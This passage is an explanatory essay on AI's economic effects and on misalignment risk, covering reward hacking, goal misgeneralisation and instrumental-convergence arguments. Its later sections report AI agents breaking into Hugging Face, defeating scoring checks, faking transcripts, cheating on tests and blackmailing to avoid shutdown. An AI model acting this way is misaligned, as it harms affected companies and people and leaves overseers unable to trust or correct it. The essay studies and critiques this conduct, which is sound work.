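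AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, such as customer service, but by less than 19%. It is also unclear whether juniors are affected most everywhere. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but did not fall significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

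### Pay and labour's share of income

Employers could also keep the gains from AI by holding down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, think this is happening. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable loss of jobs. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year in income, or roughly $4,800 each.

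Their conclusion depends on the assumption that pay grew at similar rates in exposed and unexposed occupations before AI arrived. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that wages in exposed occupations were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, which casts doubt on that assumption. The payroll study found that employers had adjusted the number of young workers much more than base pay. Frank and colleagues also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings even where nearly everyone uses a chatbot.

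Freelancers are more exposed because they agree a new price for each job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after the release of ChatGPT. The drop was fairly small, but the software was much worse then than it is now.

The broadest measure is the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the US it was 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 on (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*) and was 53.0% in the third quarter.

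So workers have lost roughly 13 points since 1960, between 9 and 12 of them before language models came into wide use. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) names weaker unions and the move of factory work to cheaper countries as long-run causes. AI may have added to the latest drop, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in US businesses rose 1.0% after inflation, less than half the 2.1% rise in output per hour. But in about a third of OECD countries, real wages are below their level of five years earlier, according to Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026). The OECD does not blame AI for this, or for unemployment, which is close to its record low. A harder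 question is whether workers would keep any bargaining power if employers no longer needed them.

### Who keeps the gains?

In the translation example, the agency and its customers were arguing over $1. The $9 that goes to the suppliers matters much more, and how much of it is profit depends on how many companies can sell equally good software.

Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, by the economist Noah Smith, argues that a few AI companies could earn high profits for a long time. Smith had thought AI might become like solar power or airlines, vital industries with thin margins. He changed his mind when AI agents that write software began to earn Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal of money, while Meta and xAI, which had been near the front, seemed unable to keep up.

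Smith also thinks some customers will always need the best model. If criminals use a very good AI system to attack a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, almost regardless of price. He expects the same in lawsuits, financial trading, fraud prevention and advertising, where beating the other side's system matters more than how good a system is. Two rival companies that each buy a better system may gain no advantage over each other, and much of what they pay the supplier would be rent.

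The first argument against this is that the leading AI companies face competition. Smith concedes that Google and several Chinese developers could catch up if progress slows, and he quotes the economist Jason Furman, who called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". Many of the Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. That limits what other companies can charge for a model of the same quality.

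Prices so far support this. Stanford University's AI Index found that using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens, or short pieces of text, in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. A business that only needs what the best model could do two years ago now pays very little for it.

These two arguments apply to different customers. Competition quickly cuts the price of any given ability, but the leading companies can still charge a lot for the newest models. A restaurant can translate its menu with last year's model, while a bank facing a cyberattack needs the latest one. How much the owners of AI keep will therefore depend on how many buyers need the newest model and how long each lead lasts. Fast-growing revenue does not show how much they keep, because the companies spend enormous sums on research and computers to stay ahead.

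Users also get value from AI that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this value by offering Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted about $98 on average. Across some 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. A few people who ask for a lot can raise the average considerably, and some of the value cancels out, as when job applicants use AI mainly because other applicants do. Even so, the gain is probably large, since many people pay nothing for a tool they use every day.

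But the gains from AI do not always go to the people who lose income because of it. A translator who loses work can still use a free chatbot, but it does not replace a salary, and the profits go to shareholders. For this reason, some people propose giving the public a stake in AI companies.

### Costs for everyone else

Some of the costs of AI fall on people who neither sell it nor lose work to it, most clearly in the case of electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern US, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025.

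Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market, calculated what the auction would have cost without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total (63%) to them. It attributed $23.1 billion to them over that auction and the next two. Customers throughout the region, including households that never use AI, pay these costs through their bills. PJM expected the second auction to add 1% to 5% to some customers' bills.

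Power companies, not AI companies, collect this money. PJM pays the same price to every plant in an area, so much of the increase went to the owners of plants that were already running. Their gain is a rent in the strict sense, at least until the high price leads someone to build new plants.

Data centres do not have to raise bills. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where electricity demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the power lines. But in PJM's region, demand has grown faster than companies can build and connect new plants, though much of that demand is only forecast. Regulators can also decide who pays, for instance by making data centres cover the cost of new capacity.

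Borrowing could spread the cost of a failure in the same way. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that debt for AI is adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If the AI company gets into financial trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer.

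Shareholders will keep most of the profits if AI earns what investors expect, but if it doesn't, pension savers will lose money along with shareholders, and banks may lend less to businesses unrelated to AI. These losses have not happened, and any other investment boom of this size would carry much the same risk.

Writers and artists have a more direct complaint, because AI companies trained their models on creative work without paying for it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement covers piracy rather than training, because the judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training a model on books was legal under US copyright law but downloading pirated copies to keep in a library was not. Under his ruling, a company that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the authors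 nothing more.

Other judges have taken different views. In a case against Meta, also in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence. But he wrote that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, since the models could flood the market with competing works. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed German copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

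Chhabria's point about competing works is the strongest reason to call this extraction. When the translation agency switched to software, the translator lost a customer to a cheaper rival. If the software learned from the translator's published work, the translator also helped make that rival possible and got nothing for it. It is hard to work out how much any one person is owed, because a model learns from millions of works and would be almost as good without any single one of them.

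## Why might an AI be dangerous when nobody misuses it?

Overcharging, refused insurance claims and lower wages all benefit somebody, usually whoever owns the software. The second view is about harm that might benefit nobody, not even the AI's owners.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about what will be true by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets them out before criticising them:

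1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
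6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

Carlsmith judges each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. In a hypothetical example, someone who gives every claim an 80% chance should give the conclusion about 26%, while someone who gives every claim 60% should give it about 5%. Small disagreements about each claim can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Most of the debate is about the third and fourth claims.

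In this debate, a system has a goal if it reliably acts to bring something about, even when conditions change, whether or not it has feelings or ill will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat. It quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's point that people building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants.

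### What training rewards

Training only makes a language model's high-scoring behaviour more likely. It does not let developers write in a goal the way a programmer writes an instruction, and nobody can simply open the trained model and read its goals. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that warns about superintelligence, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that developers know what data they put in but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after".

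Thorstad gives examples of reward hacking from very simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes in its simulated garden. It stopped watering them and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry ones. Another agent had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its score depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the agent let go. It turned the red brick on end and let it fall.

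The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same fault in a superintelligence. Somebody, acting out of goodwill rather than greed, asks it to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to test drugs.

Thorstad thinks such stories come from a time when programmers expected to write goals as short formulas. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. Its answer ruled out giving anyone tumours, because the aim would be to save lives. Thorstad concludes that language models understand morality too well to make this kind of mistake.

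His test weakens the idea of an AI that takes every request literally, but Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI may recognise what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it. They cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. What a model says it would do is also weak evidence of what it will do halfway through a long task, when it has tools and is being scored.

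### A wrong goal can pass the tests

An AI system could learn the wrong goal even if it scores perfectly in training, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints, and staff carefully check whether it has solved each customer's problem. All the customers in training keep writing until they get help, so an agent that aims to solve problems and an agent that aims to stop the messages will earn the same score. The difference appears only when the company gives the agent a new power, such as blocking senders.

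Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in simple games. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also to value the keys themselves, so in a setting with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and when it moved somewhere else, it destroyed the forest there.

Developers can reduce reward hacking by improving how they score the agent. If the scoring was right but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it, they would instead have to train the agent in more varied conditions or find a way to inspect its goals directly.

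Thorstad expects varied training to prevent most goal misgeneralisation. Language models learn from text on nearly every subject, whereas the agent with the keys was trained on only one small game. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but argues that it can be harmless, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He also argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation involves an error nearly large enough to make a system willing to disempower humanity.

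Developers can only correct the errors they find. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. A system with a bad goal would also have a reason to hide it, since developers would retrain it if they knew. Developers also cannot safely test a system in the most important situation, where it really could escape their control. They can only simulate that situation, and a capable system may notice the difference.

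### Why staying on suits most goals

A wrong goal could lead an AI to do worse things than hoard keys in a game. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, almost regardless of its ultimate purpose. Russell gives the example of a robot that has to survive in order to fetch coffee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea and named it instrumental convergence, "instrumental" because the system pursues these things as a means to something else.

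Bostrom combined this with a second claim, that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have a use for all the computers it could get, and it might treat people as obstacles or raw material.

A small calculation shows why staying on might suit most goals. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, after which it does nothing more, or keep running and do one of three things: write poems, sort photographs or prove theorems. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of these four outcomes a random value. Each is equally likely to be the most valuable, so staying on is best three times in four.

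The agent has no fear of death in this example. It stays on because three of the four things it might value most require it to be running. The result depends only on the number of outcomes on each side:

| Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 time in 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 times in 4 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 times in 100 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 time in 4 |

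Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a much more general version that does not require every value to be equally likely. Suppose an agent values being off at 10 and the other three outcomes at 5, 2 and 0. This agent accepts being switched off. The same four numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The agent prefers being off in the 6 arrangements where "off" gets the 10, and prefers staying on in the other 18. The theorem is that, whatever numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the other choice.

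The power of a position here means roughly the value an agent can expect to get from it, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Being switched off leads to one outcome, worth 50 on average, while staying on lets the agent choose the best of three, worth 75 on average. The agent therefore has more power if it stays on.

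The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes assume. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues show that an action can give an agent more power without being more likely to be the best action, because gaining power can be a detour. They also only conjecture that an agent would go on to take resources from others, and an agent that stayed switched on and just sorted photographs would also be consistent with the theorem.

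One of Thorstad's objections uses the last row of the table. Suppose developers replace the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine of these and only three other outcomes, an agent with a random goal would probably prefer to count sheep. So if the counting argument is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a clever agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and then we can predict little about its choice from the number of outcomes.

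A defender of the argument can accept the second answer and count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. A running system can reach far more of those than any collection of sheep-counting states contains. But this reply requires some knowledge of what the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

### Trained goals are not random draws

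The calculation also assumes that an agent could easily have had any of the shuffled goals. Thorstad gives the example of a man who meets an old lady at a road crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at –100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but nobody concludes that he had a one-in-two chance of becoming one. His values came from his upbringing, and being able to commit blackmail and murder as well would not make him any more dangerous. An AI gets its goals from training, which is much more like an upbringing than a random draw.

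This is a good objection to any forecast that rests on the theorem alone, but it leaves open which behavior training encourages. If developers reward an agent for finishing long tasks, they also reward whatever helps it finish, and an agent that runs out of time or computing power usually fails. Training could then teach an agent to keep running and gather resources without any random draw.

Developers could try to punish an AI whenever they see it seeking power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that this may backfire. Because power often helps an agent earn rewards, the agent could learn to seek it discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. But developers can also reward an agent for stopping when asked. Researchers cannot calculate which lesson a particular system will learn, so they have to observe how trained systems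 behave.

### Wanting power and wanting it enough

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes Bostrom's argument even after granting his assumption that a superintelligence might have random desires. He concludes that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Keeping more choices open can mean staying on, as in the example above, but in other decisions it may not.

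Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values his time more. Likewise, a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

The milk example works because the task is short. If a company asks an agent to run a research programme for five years, resources it gains in the first month can help it for the remaining 59 months. Gallow's objection is therefore stronger for errands than for the long, open-ended projects that AI companies hope to automate.

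Other philosophers question particular steps in the argument. Bostrom and Gallow both expect an agent to protect its goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational without doing so. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and finds that the existing accounts do not support the frightening conclusion.

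Thorstad's main complaint is that the argument fails to distinguish three claims of very different strength. Money is useful for most goals, so many people try to earn some. But few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take permanent control of humanity, partly because they care about others as well as about money. He argues that showing AI is an existential threat requires showing that AI systems will seek power even if that means disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may give some weight to the people who live in them.

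Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because it is useful for most of them. But he doubts that the idea predicts much in ordinary cases, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. A hospital manager and a newspaper editor, for example, have different kinds of power, and which is greater depends on what someone wants to do with it. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

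If Tarsney is right, the argument applies less to today's agents than to the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind. Most people don't want to seize the world, and anyone who tried would probably fail. A superintelligence might have a good chance of succeeding, so safety would depend on whether training had given it enough concern for people not to try. Thorstad thinks even imperfect training would probably do that, but his critics think nobody yet knows how to make sure of it or how to check.

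Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the most pessimistic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes them as the founder and the president of Bensinger's institute. Yudkowsky's best-known summary is that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The objections above are strong reasons to doubt their near-certainty, but someone who thinks the risk is 5% can accept most of those objections and still be worried.

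### Could people correct it?

Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not count on noticing and repairing a wrong goal in a superintelligence. It would have reason to resist, because being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had. It might spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into important systems to gain bargaining power. They compare people trying to control it to small children trying to control an adult. They think the only chance to stop such a system is before it becomes superintelligent.

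The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They accept that AI may keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A chess program can beat every human player and still control nothing beyond the board. An AI system becomes powerful when people connect it to bank accounts, machines and other systems, and people can decide how much access to give it.

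Many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from ordinary engineering. An organisation can give an AI agent access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and set limits that stop it automatically. It can also audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. They do not want a person to approve every action, because a busy employee would soon approve everything without looking.

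They also expect organisations to discover bad goals early. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system could instead behave well until it has enough power to do harm, but they call such deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

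For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. In early 2025, astronomers similarly gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, and astronomers kept measuring YR4 because they could not yet rule out a collision.

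Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control is strongest where AI spreads slowly through hospitals, banks and factories, and people have time to learn at each stage. It is weaker inside the AI companies. They expect most risks to come from using AI rather than from developing it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. AI also does a growing share of the research at these companies, so it already has access to the computers used to build its successors. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the break-in, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice but not their confidence that companies will follow it.

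Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The argument is about human attackers, but it would apply equally to an agent acting against its owner.

Two of their predictions from 2025 also look less secure now. They thought that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous. Yet Christiano describes developers training agents to maximise reward, and the best agents now complete research tasks that take experts days. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues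 titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Whether it refutes the prediction depends on how much the listeners had to lose, since changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to hand over a password.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that AI will not necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies, even though its effects may well be gradual at first. Unlike electricity, AI could help design better versions of itself. Narayanan still expected change to take decades when he spoke to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in 2026. But he also called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them, according to Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

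### What better owners could and could not change

Misalignment is a threat of its own because it would remain even if every AI owner meant well. Suppose a charity with no shareholders trains an AI system to find cures for cancer and promises to give them all away. The charity has no reason to overcharge anyone, but it still has to train the system with a score that only approximates what it wants. It also cannot read the system's goals, and the system may behave differently once it detects that a test is over.

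Good intentions would still help, because the charity could wait. It could spend an extra year on tests, keep the system off the internet or decide not to build it. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has much less freedom to do these things. The danger therefore comes from both an unsolved technical problem and people's decision to go ahead anyway.

People inside the industry describe this pressure too. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow AI development. She also quotes Christiano as saying that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

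Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence could lead each country to lower its safety standards to keep up with the other. They think China does not yet appear set on such a race, so the United States could start one by acting as if it were already under way. They also worry that if the first very capable systems behave well, companies and governments may stop checking carefully, just as decades without nuclear war have made people too confident that deterrence will always work.

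Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races of this kind are an old problem with a known remedy. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once cut corners on safety because much of the harm fell on other people. Regulation made the companies pay for the harm they did, and the races ended. But regulators in those industries could learn from one disaster how to prevent the next. The same approach can work for AI as long as the early accidents are small enough to recover from.

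## Have AI systems acted against their makers' wishes?

They have, although most of the documented cases come from tests, and the agents were mostly trying to get a better score. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders study its records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

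### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents and gave each one a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which would prove that the attack had worked. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw offered no way to reach the data, so those tasks were unintentionally impossible.

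Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

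Language models write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators infer what an agent "believed" or "wanted" from this text and its actions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without attacking the program, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that a second check would search the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had got the data the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how it worked.

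Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared systems or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

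The third row fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will gather resources because those resources may be useful for something. His prediction about survival fits less well, because some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own run so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing and so had little to lose, but an agent that valued staying switched on for its own sake would not have volunteered.

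Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Many had noted that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent went ahead on the grounds that its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Refusals were rare:

- One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.
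- A third asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea.

No agent tried to alert a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what individual agents wrote and did, found only three to six agents that considered doing so. They decided it was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could address the second reason with little effort by giving every agent a way to report problems.

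The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, though all those the investigators found were small trials. In their reasoning, the agents wrote about fooling the automatic scoring and hardly ever about hiding from people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a falsified transcript would also mislead people who read it.

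### What the investigators could not establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke at length with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues disclose that the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

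The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. The findings about motives are therefore less certain than the scale of the attack, which is well established.

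OpenAI and the investigators also agreed that the investigation would not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for predicting what a more capable system would do. One researcher suggested a partial answer to the first question: OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they so readily took orders from strangers on a message board.

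### The record before July

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue METR began for that report, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring, if in place, could have caught all 44.

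The catalogue does not measure how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. Anthropic's larger share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its models behave. A company that looks for incidents and reports them will seem worse in such a list than one that does neither.

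METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. It also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission), but could not keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

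METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July attack partly supported this prediction, because hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own for days. However, they were still trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had started them and was paying for their computers. Many of them stopped at once on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack faded. Nobody has reported that they copied themselves elsewhere to carry on.

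Anthropic had similar-looking incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. If it believed the website was part of the exercise, it was doing roughly what the testers had asked, and the mistake was theirs. A more careful agent might have noticed that the company was real, but these attacks are much weaker evidence of misalignment than the OpenAI case, in which many agents recorded that they were breaking the rules.

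At least one incident happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into changing his mind.

### How often do models cheat?

Tests give a better idea of how often this happens than a list of incidents can. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

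Two later benchmarks compared more companies. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results from the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
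|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, five models | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rows cannot be compared with each other, because each organisation set different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Within a row, the differences between companies are very large. The UK institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. This counts against the idea that misalignment simply grows with ability. A company that tries hard enough can apparently reduce cheating a lot, at least in tests.

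Even a low rate of cheating can add up. Gray Swan points out that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day in ordinary work. If an agent has 50 such opportunities in a week and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, it has about a 33% chance of cheating at least once.

Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered neither figure reliable.

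### Models facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that became the most famous example of misalignment. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In many runs, models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his plans. Models from several developers did this or something similar, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test.

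At first Anthropic did not know whether it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to remove something the model picked up earlier. It now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the model's initial training on text, and that later safety training did not remove it. Nearly all of that safety training consisted of conversations, so it did little to prepare the model for situations where it could send emails and use other tools. If Anthropic is right, the blackmail had a different cause from reward hacking, and better scoring alone would not have prevented it.

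To fix the problem, researchers first trained a model on examples in which it resisted temptations much like those in the test, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. They then got the same improvement from a very different set of examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

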